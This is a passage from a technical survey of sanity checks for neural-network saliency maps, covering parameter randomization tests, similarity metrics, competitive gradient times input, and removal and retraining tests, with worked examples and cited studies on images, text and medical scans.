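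Random weights also change the record of which ReLUs were on, so the record's importance doesn't fully explain why the maps survive. Nie and colleagues fill this gap with a proof for a random network with one convolutional layer. Let y be a small patch of the image, wᵢ a filter applied to it, and Vᵢ the weight that connects the filter's output to the class score. The patch's part of the map is proportional to

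Σᵢ h(Vᵢ) wᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ · y > 0.

For the gradient, h(V) is just V. For Guided Backpropagation, h(V) = max(V, 0), because the method discards negative signals on the way back.

A patch of two pixels shows the effect. Let the patch be y = (3, 0), and let the four filters be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two are on. If both have weight V = 1, the gradient is (2, 0), which has the same pattern as the patch. This happens because a filter is on only if it points roughly the same way as the patch, and the parts perpendicular to the patch tend to cancel. But if the weights are V = 1 and V = −1, the gradient is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which looks nothing like the patch. Guided Backpropagation drops the filter with the negative weight and returns (1, 1), a rough match that improves as more filters are added.

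If all the weights are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation c, the average term for Guided Backpropagation is c²/2π times the unit vector in the direction of y. For the gradient, the average term is zero, which leaves only noise. With enough filters, Guided Backpropagation therefore approximately reproduces the image from random weights, whichever class the tester selects.

The redrawing works because each filter covers only a few pixels. Nie and colleagues calculate that around a thousand filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, are enough to reproduce the image closely. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters gave a recognizable picture of a cat, while a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden neurons gave noise. On a smaller version of the image, even a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons did worse than a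 convolutional network with 64 filters.

In a trained network, Guided Backpropagation recovers only part of the image, because the trained filters no longer point in all directions and some patches activate none of them. Nie and colleagues tested which layers matter by mixing trained and random weights in VGG-16. As they used trained weights in more of the convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the map. Once those layers were trained, randomizing the final, fully connected layers hardly changed the map. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred the map, while randomizing only a late one had little visible effect.

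They also altered a picture of a panda very slightly so that the network called it a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map barely changed. Nie and colleagues conclude that the method is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. This goes a little too far, because the early layers determine which patterns are available to the later ones. But the Guided Backpropagation map does not show why the network chose "busby" over "panda", since it looks almost the same for both.

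### Backward passes that forget where they started

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can fail the same test for another reason. Sixt and colleagues showed that the z⁺ rule, a version of LRP that credits only positive contributions, loses information about the class being explained.

Each layer of the backward pass multiplies the credit by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes two thirds of its credit to the neuron directly below it and one third to the other neuron in that layer.

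| Layers passed | Credit that started at "cat" | Credit that started at "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.44, 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.502, 0.498 | 0.498, 0.502 |

After five layers, the explanations of "cat" and "dog" are practically the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix if the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. A rank-one matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The top layers can then change only the map's scale or sign, and the scale is lost when software rescales the map for display.

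They measured this on 200 images per network, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. For a picture with both a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the z⁺ rule gave almost identical maps for the two animals. To test the mechanism, they fed two random vectors into the backward pass in place of real credit and compared the outputs. For most of the modified methods, the two outputs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

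DeepLIFT did not converge, apparently because its positive and negative credit can affect each other as they pass back through the network. When Sixt and colleagues kept the two kinds of credit separate, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence for their explanation, because this interaction was the only thing they changed.

A popular repair uses a rule that assigns both positive and negative credit in the fully connected layers and keeps the one-sided rule for the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights then changed the maps, but this does not show that the repaired method passes the test. Sixt and colleagues found that the top layers could only brighten or dim whole regions, not make the map pick out different details within a region.

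Insensitivity to the later layers may not matter in every application. Sixt and colleagues mention a study that used the z⁺ rule to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Low-level local features may be enough for this task, because they are predictive and the scans contain little conflicting evidence. This is plausible, but a doctor could not confirm it from the maps, because they would look much the same if the later layers had learned something else.

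The rank-one theorem does not cover Guided Backpropagation, because that method selects which signals to discard at each layer instead of multiplying by a fixed matrix. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) argues that both methods still fail for the same reason. Each removes terms that would make the backward signal less similar to the network's activity, so the signal resembles that activity more at every layer and resembles the image at the input.

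Their account implies that random weights should leave the maps recognizable as long as the weights point equally in all directions, even if they aren't normally distributed. In tests on VGG-16, weights drawn from a ring, which meet this condition, preserved the maps about as well as normally distributed weights did, while weights drawn from a square did much worse. Zheng and colleagues also set most of the weights in the top layers to zero, and the maps lost much of their content. They take this as evidence against Sixt and colleagues, whose theory they read as implying that no change to the top layers can matter. But zeroing most of a matrix can easily produce zero or orthogonal columns, which the rank-one theorem excludes. The experiment does show that maps that are insensitive to randomizing the weights can still be sensitive to other changes in them.

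Zheng and colleagues suggest reading these maps as pictures of the input information the network uses, not as importance scores. That seems a fair description of a Guided Backpropagation map from a trained network, which omits leaves and branches but keeps the edges of the bird. By reading the maps this way, Zheng and colleagues also concede the main point of the randomization tests, since people usually read a saliency map as scores for one particular output.

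### How much of the map should change

A faithful map can stay partly the same when the top layers of a network are randomized. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) divide the network into lower layers φ, which keep their trained weights, and upper layers g, which are randomized, so the output is g(φ(x)). If φ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel, whatever g is. A sound method should therefore score the pixel zero both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps partly alike.

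They illustrate this by randomizing everything above layer 12 of VGG-16. In LRP maps of their test photographs, a lake surface and a lawn were unimportant both before and after the randomization, and they were already unimportant to the activity at layer 12. A method that scored better on the test by changing these areas too would have to be less faithful, for example by adding noise.

A network's architecture can also keep its output from changing much when layers are randomized. A ResNet has skip connections, which copy the activity at one layer past the next. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores. If the output has hardly changed, a similar map is the right result. A tester should therefore report how much the output changed at each step, and treat a similar map as a failure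 only where the output changed a lot.

This defence gets weaker as the randomization moves down the network, and at the last step no trained layers remain. It also does not justify the z⁺ rule giving the same map for "cat" and "dog", since no weights change in that comparison.

The comparison also depends on the choice of images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, treat the test as a causal question about how training affects the map. The task can confound the comparison because it affects both the trained weights and the test images. If every photograph has one large object against a plain background, a trained network will rely on the object, and a random network may also respond most strongly to it because that is where the edges are. Correct maps for the two networks would then look alike. Yona and Greenfeld instead combined several objects or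 parts of objects in one image to control where the relevant features were. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. This fits the findings of Nie and colleagues, because trained convolutional layers can filter out an irrelevant object that random layers would reproduce in the map.

### Object detectors, X-rays and transformers

The test needs only a network with learned weights, so researchers can apply it beyond image classifiers, even to language models. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied it to three networks that draw boxes around objects and name them. They made maps for the class and for the box coordinates, using Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and smoothed versions of both. To score the effect of random weights, they inspected maps from 15 images and gave points for changes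 such as a different texture.

| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

A higher score means that the maps changed more. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that success depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. They also give a simpler explanation for Guided Backpropagation's high score on EfficientDet-D0. This detector has no ReLUs, so the method has nothing to modify and returns roughly the ordinary gradient. Its score is therefore effectively the gradient's score. On Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern that made the maps look alike. The result for SSD is unclear because Padmanabhan and colleagues first report that every method passed on every detector, but later describe SSD's maps as insensitive to random weights.

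For the label test, they trained SSD on sonar images of marine debris with random class labels and noise added to the box coordinates. They count all the methods as passing, but for some objects the maps differed only in intensity and texture. That standard is easy to meet, because almost any method that uses the weights at all would produce different intensities for a different network.

There is little medical evidence. Adebayo and colleagues trained an Inception v4 network to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. For the X-ray they show, the Guided Backpropagation map was nearly identical to one from a network with completely random weights. A doctor could easily have taken either map as evidence that the network had learned to examine the right bones. But this is one image, and the bug in the code may have affected the comparison. An X-ray also has little background for trained layers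 to filter out, so the two maps might look alike even with the bug fixed.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, ran cascading randomization on a transformer that they had designed to be easier to interpret. The squares of the image do not exchange information through attention, as they do in a standard vision transformer. The score for a class is a sum with one term per square, and the saliency map displays those terms. This design lowers accuracy somewhat, with the larger model getting 75.0% on ImageNet, against 81.1% for the standard transformer DeiT-B.

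Randomizing the final classifier alone lowered the correlation between the old and new maps to below 0.5, and randomizing further layers made little difference. Jeanneret and colleagues infer that the highlighted regions are the ones the model actually uses. The test alone cannot support this, because a map of random noise would have changed even more. A better reason to trust their maps is that the terms add up to the class score by construction. This is not guaranteed in a standard transformer, so a good result on this model is little evidence of how well Grad-CAM or attention-based maps would do on commonly used transformers.

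## How the change between two maps is measured

The same parameter randomization test on the same network can lead to opposite verdicts, depending on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. Suppose an image has four pixels with values (0, 0, 4, 4). The trained network's gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1), and the randomized network's gradient is (1, 1, −1, 1). Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 4, −4) for the trained network and (0, 0, −4, 4) for the randomized one. Taking absolute values turns both maps into (0, 0, 4, 4), so there is no measured change. If the signs are kept, both nonzero scores reverse, and the third pixel now counts against the class while the fourth counts for it.

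### Rank correlation and structural similarity

Adebayo and colleagues relied heavily on Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each pixel's score with its rank within the map, gives tied pixels their average rank, and correlates the two maps' ranks. In the example, the signed scores have ranks (2.5, 2.5, 4, 1) before randomization and (2.5, 2.5, 1, 4) after it, so the correlation is −1. With absolute values, the ranks are (1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5) both times, so the correlation is 1. Adebayo and colleagues reported correlations for both signed scores and absolute values.

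They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers developed to estimate how alike two pictures look. It compares the maps patch by patch. For patches A and B,

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance and σ_AB the covariance of the two patches. The small constants C₁ and C₂ stop the fractions from becoming unstable where both maps are nearly flat. If the four pixels form one patch, both means are 0, both variances are 8 and the covariance is −8, so the SSIM is close to −1. With absolute values it is 1.

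On larger maps, SSIM can miss a reversal even when the tester keeps the signs. For maps scaled to run from −1 to 1, C₂ is usually 0.0036. If the scores in a patch have a standard deviation of 0.5, reversing every sign makes the second fraction (−0.5 + 0.0036)/(0.5 + 0.0036), or about −0.99. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the same reversal gives (−0.0002 + 0.0036)/(0.0002 + 0.0036), or about 0.89. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map by its extreme values, so a few very high scores could make the standard deviation in most patches too small for SSIM to detect a reversal. This may be why SSIM stayed high for Integrated Gradients in their tests, even though they calculated it on signed maps.

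### The split verdict on products of input and gradient

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that random networks produced maps visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained ones. In a reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for Integrated Gradients to two choices, taking absolute values and counting the black pixels. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the input, so a black pixel scores zero for any network if the baseline is black.

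Nearly 80% of a typical image of a handwritten digit is black. With absolute values, all those pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps, which looks like agreement. If a share z of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation of two large maps is about

3z / (3z + (1 − z)²).

When the scores are ranked without their signs, the zeros at black pixels create a rank correlation between the two maps of 0.86 if half the pixels are black and 0.98 if 80% are. Keeping the signs puts the zeros in the middle of the ranking, between the negative and positive scores, so they no longer create a correlation.

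Sundararajan and Taly checked this on 50 digit images. The signed correlation fell to zero as they randomized the network. When they took absolute values and left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply after they randomized the output layer, then levelled off at about 0.4. Two maps made by multiplying an image by unrelated random vectors have almost the same correlation, 0.424, so the remaining similarity seems to come from the brightness of the pixels. The sum of the raw scores, which completeness ties to the network's output, also shrank towards zero as they randomized the network. They point out that scaling each map for display hides this change.

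Adebayo and colleagues addressed these concerns in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by reporting the correlation with and without signs. The two groups now largely agree on the numbers but differ in emphasis, as Sundararajan and Taly defend the scores while Adebayo and colleagues warn about the pictures. A sensible rule is to compare maps in the form people will see. If a hospital's software displays absolute values, its users can't see the signs, which are the part of an Integrated Gradients map that changed most, and that loss should count against the display in the test.

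### Images and text

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran Integrated Gradients with and without the factor (x − x′) to measure the effect of the multiplication. On an Inception image classifier with randomized layers, the SSIM without the factor was almost half the SSIM with it. Randomizing the last layer was enough to bring the rank correlation close to zero for both versions.

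They then tested BERT, a language model, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The maps changed thoroughly with or without the factor, and their median cosine similarity to the original maps was close to zero. One reason is that a language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the word's importance is the sum of the scores for those numbers, so positive and negative scores cancel. Another is that text has no equivalent of the black background, because ordinary words are not represented by lists of zeros.

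Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images, but this conclusion depends on the similarity score. They used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. With rank correlation, the medians were near zero for both. Their advice to compare maps with and without multiplication by the input is useful either way, since it shows how much of a map's visible structure comes from the image.

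### Noise can look like sensitivity

Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their similarity scores by comparing real saliency maps for 50 images with random noise. All the average similarities were within 0.005 of zero, so a high similarity between two maps means they resemble each other. But the same result also shows a weakness of the test, because a method that returned new random noise every time would appear perfectly sensitive to the weights.

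Binder and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the covariance between two maps is not negative, the expected size of the SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero, as it is for unrelated noise. They proved similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between scaled maps.

Noise can make a poor method look better. Suppose each map is the sum of a pattern that depends only on the image, with variance 1, and independent noise with variance v. The correlation between the maps before and after the weights are randomized is then 1/(1 + v). Without noise it is 1, and the method fails. With v = 3 it is 0.25, which looks much better, although the map depends no more on what the network has learned. A tester could detect this by comparing the trained network's maps for two almost identical copies of the image. If the noise differs between the copies, the correlation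 between their maps is also 0.25, so randomizing the weights made no difference.

The gradients of deep ReLU networks can vary erratically, much like noise. After scaling, two unrelated maps that average zero have an expected mean squared difference of 2. Binder and colleagues found values close to 2 for the gradient and Integrated Gradients, which they consider suspicious. These values do not prove that the maps are noise, since an accurate map could also change completely when the network does.

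Their other evidence is a removal test that ranked the methods very differently. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred patches and measured how far the network's prediction fell, using 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This shows that a map can do poorly under randomization and still be useful for finding influential regions. But a map that outlines the main object can do well on a removal test while looking the same for every class, so the two results for Guided Backpropagation are compatible.

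### Pass or fail, not a ranking

Skip connections and unresponsive inputs are not the only reasons why an accurate map may stay partly the same after randomization. Binder and colleagues also show that strong signals tend to stay influential. Suppose a randomized neuron receives two equally large groups of inputs, and every input in the first group is at least five times as strong as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the second group matches or exceeds it is at most

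½ − arctan(5)/π ≈ 0.06.

If a bird strongly activates the last trained layer, it will probably still affect the random layers above it. A saliency map that continues to highlight the bird may therefore be correct for the randomized network.

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the weights, but they recommend using the test only to decide whether randomization has any effect, not to rank methods that pass. This is good advice, though a binary test still needs a threshold. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) takes one from research that links SSIM values to how similar two pictures look to people. This threshold is suited to testing whether a viewer would notice the change, but a method that produces noise would still pass.

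Even without fresh noise, a pass is weak evidence of accuracy. A method could use the weights only to seed a random-number generator. It would pass because it would return the same map for the same network and a completely different one after randomization, but its maps would reveal nothing about what either network relies on.

### The choice of task

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld argue that the training task can confound the test, and they recommend comparing maps across several tasks. On ordinary digit images, Guided Backpropagation gives similar maps for trained and random networks. They therefore trained another network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Its Guided Backpropagation map of an intact digit clearly differed from the random network's map.

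Another experiment used pairs of ImageNet photographs placed side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and a network trained to name only the object from the first of two groups of classes. The network reached about 77% accuracy. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for this network, but they highlighted both photographs for a random network and for one without the extra training.

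These examples refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation maps never depend on training. They are weaker evidence that the maps explain a decision, since trained early layers could filter out the baboon on their own. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye, on only a few examples. A method that succeeds on specially designed tasks may still fail on ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the requirement may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods, since both methods they tested met it.

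### Two repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two new versions of the parameter randomization test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One, Smooth MPRT, reduces noise in the maps before comparing them. It makes 50 copies of an image, adds slight random noise to each, and averages the 50 resulting maps for each network. It also randomizes the layers from the bottom up, so that trained early layers cannot pass their features on to random later ones.

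On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging strongly raised the SSIM for methods based on the plain gradient but hardly changed it for Guided Backpropagation or LRP with the z⁺ rule, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. However, the largest gap between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes seems to explain only about a tenth of the gap.

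Every method's maps also changed more when Hedström and colleagues randomized the network from the bottom up rather than from the top down, although accuracy fell to chance after one layer in either order. Even the maps from Guided Backpropagation and the z⁺ rule, which had seemed almost insensitive to randomization, changed noticeably. This conflicts with the report by Adebayo and colleagues that Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed whichever layer they randomized, a result that Sixt and colleagues traced partly to a bug. The larger changes do not show that the maps depend on the later layers, because randomizing from the bottom up disrupts the early layers first.

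The second version, Efficient MPRT, compares only the trained network and a fully random one, and does not compare their maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each map into 100 bins and calculates the entropy ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they are spread evenly over many. The result is

q = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

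If 80% of the trained network's scores fall into one bin and 20% into another, ξ is 0.50. If the random network's scores are spread evenly over four bins, ξ is 1.39 and q is about 1.8. A positive q is desired, on the assumption that a random network's map should be more complex.

This avoids the bias towards noise but ignores where the scores are. In the four-pixel example, both maps contain two zeros, one 4 and one −4, so q is 0 even though every nonzero score has changed sign. Shuffling a map's pixels would not affect q either. It is therefore best to combine this test with one that compares locations. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), an evaluation on remote-sensing images, also uses SSIM to compare one network's maps for two classes.

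Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient under Efficient MPRT, the opposite of the original finding. No method was best on every task. Hedström and colleagues included random maps as a negative control, and these ranked lower than in the original test but not always last. In some settings they narrowly beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image) or a version of LRP, which is a serious problem for a test of accuracy. This can happen because a random map is equally complex for both networks, so its q is about 0, and any method whose maps become simpler after randomization ranks below it.

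Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests themselves, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable test gives stable results after minor changes to the images or the network and different results after disruptive ones. Across 16 combinations of methods, networks and datasets, Efficient MPRT was the most reliable in nine, Smooth MPRT in seven and the original test in none. But many differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and the original test's scores of 0.52 to 0.69 overlap heavily with the new tests' scores of 0.53 to 0.74. Even a reliable test may not measure what the tester wants to know.

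The maps from all the methods changed at least somewhat under randomization, so Hedström and colleagues count every method as passing the binary version of the test. Binder and colleagues consider this version the only defensible one, but it no longer separates the main methods unless the tester requires a larger change.

Later papers have not always interpreted the new scores the same way. *REPEAT* (2024) treats a high positive Efficient MPRT score as good, as Hedström and colleagues intended. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) treats lower scores as better on all three versions. It found scores at or near zero for Grad-CAM throughout and concluded that the tests are unsuitable for that method. A score near zero indicates a large change on the original and smooth tests, but no change in complexity on the efficient one.

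### A method designed to pass

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* noted that the tests can identify only bad explanations, and doubted that optimizing for them would advance the field much. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, soon provided a good test of that prediction. Their method, competitive gradient times input, calculates a gradient-times-input map for every class. A pixel keeps its positive score for the chosen class only if no other class gives it a higher score, and keeps its negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. The method sets all other pixels to zero.

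The table applies this to a linear classifier with four pixels, where gradient times input gives each pixel's exact contribution.

| Pixel | Bird | Dog | Car | Competitive map for "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

When Gupta and Arora randomized any layer of VGG-19, the competitive map of a bird became almost blank, while the ordinary gradient-times-input map still showed the bird. When they trained a network on shuffled labels, the competitive map also lost the shape of a handwritten 3.

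The maps are blank because the classes compete for each pixel. With random gradients, each of k classes is equally likely to give a pixel its highest score, so Gupta and Arora put the probability of setting a pixel to zero at 1 − 1/k. Their rule also keeps the lowest negative scores, so the share of pixels kept should be closer to 2/k, but that is still only about 0.2% for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

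A nearly blank map describes a random network poorly, because the network's output still depends on many of the pixels. Although the competition makes the map more sensitive to randomization, it can also make the map less accurate for a trained network. In the table, setting pixel 2 to zero would lower the "bird" score from 5 to 2, yet the competitive map gives that pixel no importance. The map also loses completeness, because its scores sum to 3 instead of 5.

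Gupta and Arora could reply that pixel 2 is not a reason to choose "bird" over "dog". Removing it would lower the "dog" score by 4 and increase the lead of "bird" from 1 to 2. This defence is fair if the map is meant to explain the choice between classes, although the correct score for that comparison would be −1, not 0.

The competition only deletes scores, so it cannot create a false positive that gradient times input did not already contain. Negative controls therefore cannot detect the harm it does, but a positive control could, for example by checking whether the deleted pixels affect the output. Gupta and Arora judged the trained network's maps by eye and found them comparable in quality to ordinary gradient times input maps.

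## Removing highlighted regions and comparing with control regions

A tester can check a single saliency map of an ordinary network by removing the part of the image that the map highlights and running the network again. This needs no special dataset or altered weights. If the output hardly changes, the network did not need that part, at least for this kind of removal. If the output falls, the tester still needs to remove a matched control region to find out how much of the fall is specific to the highlighted part.

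### A highlighted region and its match

Suppose a network gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a dog, and the saliency map highlights the dog's face. Covering the face lowers the probability to 0.4, a drop of 0.5. Covering an unhighlighted control patch of the same size and shape instead lowers it from 0.9 to 0.7, a drop of 0.2. So 0.3 of the 0.5 drop is specific to the face.

The share of the drop that is specific to the face depends on the scale. If the network has only two classes, the three probabilities correspond to log-odds of 2.20, −0.41 and 0.85. Removing the face lowers the log-odds by 2.60 and removing the control patch lowers them by 1.35, so 48% of the drop is specific to the face, compared with 60% on the probability scale. It is best to choose the scale before seeing the results, and to measure the drop in the output that the map is supposed to explain.

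The result also depends on the choice of control patch. The dog's chest is about as detailed as its face, but the network may use the chest as well, in which case subtracting the chest's effect would understate the importance of the face. Averaging over several control patches makes the result depend less on any one of them.

Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tested three convolutional networks that classify lesions in mammograms as malignant or benign, using 1,345 views containing cancers that radiologists had outlined. Jaheen filled in each lesion and a 5-millimetre margin using the surrounding tissue, recorded how far the malignancy score fell, and subtracted the average fall from filling in up to five control regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The difference measures how much more the classifier relies on the lesion than on other tissue. It was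 0.34 lower in dense breasts on the log-odds scale (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.52). Adjusting for lesion type and other differences between the groups reduced the gap to 0.24 (0.02 to 0.46).

The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on or near the cancer in 58% of views of non-dense breasts but only 44% of views of dense ones. This difference could come from the classifiers rather than from a fault in Grad-CAM. If they rely less on lesions in dense breasts, a sound method should highlight those lesions less.

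Part of the gap also comes from the cases. Lesions in dense breasts were more often clusters of tiny calcium specks, which the maps located less well than solid lumps. Lesions there also stand out less from their surroundings. Jaheen measured this with a control map that marks small bright spots without using a classifier, and the control map also did worse in dense breasts. The gaps for Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion were larger than the control map's, but after correction for multiple tests the difference was statistically significant only for occlusion.

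### Removal curves and control maps

Removing a highlighted region requires choosing where it ends. Removal curves avoid this choice by plotting the model's output as pixels are removed in steps, in order of their scores. A deletion curve removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the output falls quickly if the map is good. If the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first, a good map gives a slow fall instead. An insertion curve starts from an empty image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so the output rises quickly if the map is good.

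Testers usually reduce a curve to the area under it, or to the average drop along the way. A common version of the average drop is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k of L steps, then for one image

AOPC = [Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾))] / (L + 1), with k running from 1 to L.

The table shows invented outputs for three steps that together remove the whole image.

| Order of removal | Intact | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | AOPC |
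|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.475 |
| Random | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| Least important first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.275 |

Every removal order ends with the same empty image, so an AOPC of 0.475 means little without the 0.375 for a random order as a comparison. Jaheen instead compared removing the most important pixels first with removing the least important first, and the difference had the expected sign in 94% to 99% of views. This test is fairly easy to pass because a map only has to do better than its own reverse, which a map of conspicuous detail might also do.

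A harder test compares the method with control maps made without using the model. A random map shows how well guessing would do. A centre map, usually a smooth blob in the middle of the image, is a useful control because photographers tend to put the subject there. An edge map marks fine detail. A method that reflects what the model uses should beat all three.

Published saliency methods do not always outperform control maps. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) included a random map and a centred blob when they compared methods on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The random map had an area under the deletion curve of 0.45, where lower is better, and beat two of the five earlier methods as well as the paper's own method. On insertion, where higher is better, the centred blob scored 0.74, beating four of the five earlier methods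 and tying with the default version of the paper's method.

Control maps are harder to outperform on some datasets than on others. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) scored maps for video classifiers by the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. When they removed regions within frames, a centre map scored 0.101 on one dataset, about half of Integrated Gradients' 0.205. On a dataset of instructional videos, the centre map scored 0.009 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.250.

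### Damaged images

A picture with grey holes looks unlike anything in a typical training set, so a network's output may fall because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because evidence is missing. Researchers call this the distribution problem. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on ImageNet in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained a new network on images altered in the same way, the new network reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, but the original network could not use it.

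How patches are removed can determine whether a removal test detects anything. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested saliency methods on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches in four ways: replacing them with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, or using attention masking, which leaves the pixels unchanged but makes the transformer ignore the patch. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for a random removal order and three of the saliency methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines a transformer's attention weights across layers with gradients.

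| Removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Every method looks about as good as guessing when regions are replaced with black patches, but the same maps clearly beat the random order when attention masking is used instead. The black patches were far darker than anything in the scans, and a few of them probably made the network stop responding to the rest of the image. If it gave the same three probabilities for every damaged scan, the average over the three classes would be exactly one third, which is close to the values in the first row.

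Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the methods stay close to random when the replacement value is fixed, but their figures support this mainly for black. They also stress that the ranking of methods changes with the replacement. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places, but their confidence intervals overlap in every row. The replacement affects the methods' distance from the random order much more than it affects their ranking. The classifier was also only 57% accurate on a test set of 116 scans, so the ranking may not carry over to better networks.

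### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", to deal with the distribution problem. It takes four steps:

1. Train a network and make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels of each image, say 30% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images.
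4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.

The new network was trained on images with grey pixels, so such images are no longer outside its training distribution. If its accuracy is low, the removed pixels must have contained information that the remaining ones lack.

The test covered ImageNet and datasets of birds and food, with 18 versions of saliency methods and five training runs for each setting. Removing the pixels that the gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels did, and often less. These methods were also no better than an edge detector. Averaging maps with SmoothGrad did not help. Two related methods did far better than random ranking. One squares the maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

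Part of the failure seems to come from how the test treats negative scores. Integrated Gradients gives a large negative score to a pixel that counts strongly against the class. A ranking from highest to lowest puts that pixel last, even though it still helps a new network identify the class. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, so that large negative ones ranked high, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. The poor results are therefore stronger evidence against using signed scores to rank how informative pixels are than against the maps themselves.

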